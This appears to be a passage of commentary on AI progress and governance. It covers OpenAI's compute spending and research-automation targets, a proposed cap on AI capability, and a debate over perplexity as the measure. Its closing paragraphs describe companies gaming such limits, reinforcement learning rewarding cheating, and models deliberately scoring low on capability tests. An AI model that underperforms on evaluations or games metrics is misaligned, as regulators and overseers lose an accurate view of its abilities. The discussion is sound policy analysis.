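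Cost may determine how long the trend can last. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year, and the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. dprkay noticed that spending near the top of the range had doubled in five weeks over the summer. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price, OpenAI can afford only a few more such doublings before it has to get more out of each dollar.

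OpenAI's expectations were more moderate than those of the AI Futures Project. In September, OpenAI had announced that it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days. Its next target was an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. Meeting one target early or late is weak evidence of when the company will meet the next. OpenAI also warned that research as a whole probably wouldn't speed up as much as its measures of code and experiments, because work can get stuck in many other places.

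### Limits on how capable AI may become

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree to limit how far their systems exceed human ability. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

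The idea resembles the ceiling in *AI 2040*, which both governments raise together, except that here companies would agree among themselves. It differs from the rules the AI Futures Project suggested in August, most of which limit inputs to research, such as chips or the age of the models used in it. A limit on the result is closer to what people are afraid of, but it requires measuring the result, which is getting harder. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR concluded that this was true even for models that anyone can use (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

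OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each piece before seeing it. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the pieces that actually came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N)

A model that always gives the right piece a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a one-in-two chance has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity is better. The measure appeals to regulators because nobody has to choose tasks or judge whether answers are good enough, and fresh text is always available, so models don't reach the best possible score as they do on most benchmarks.

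Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's figures on this measure and an offer to collaborate, but he thought it was a poor measure because two models with equal perplexity can differ enormously in what they can do. Once a model has learned to predict text, companies now train it further by reinforcement learning. This might take it from solving a tenth of a set of hard problems to solving most of them, without making it any better at predicting ordinary text. Tools and longer thinking time have the same effect.

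He also considered a perplexity limit easy to game. A company near the limit could stay under it by no longer improving the model's predictions and working instead on abilities that perplexity doesn't measure. Kaplan expected this to push companies towards more reinforcement learning. That would be bad for anyone worried about misalignment, because training that rewards success can also reward cheating.

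His objections to using perplexity as the only measure are convincing, and they also apply, less strongly, to the alternatives. A company could also lower its score on a capability index by having its model do badly on the tests. METR's analyses of Anthropic's index put the acceleration at a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 for the same models, so under a rule that forbade doubling the pace, the company could be well under the limit or far over it, depending on which analysis the regulator chose.
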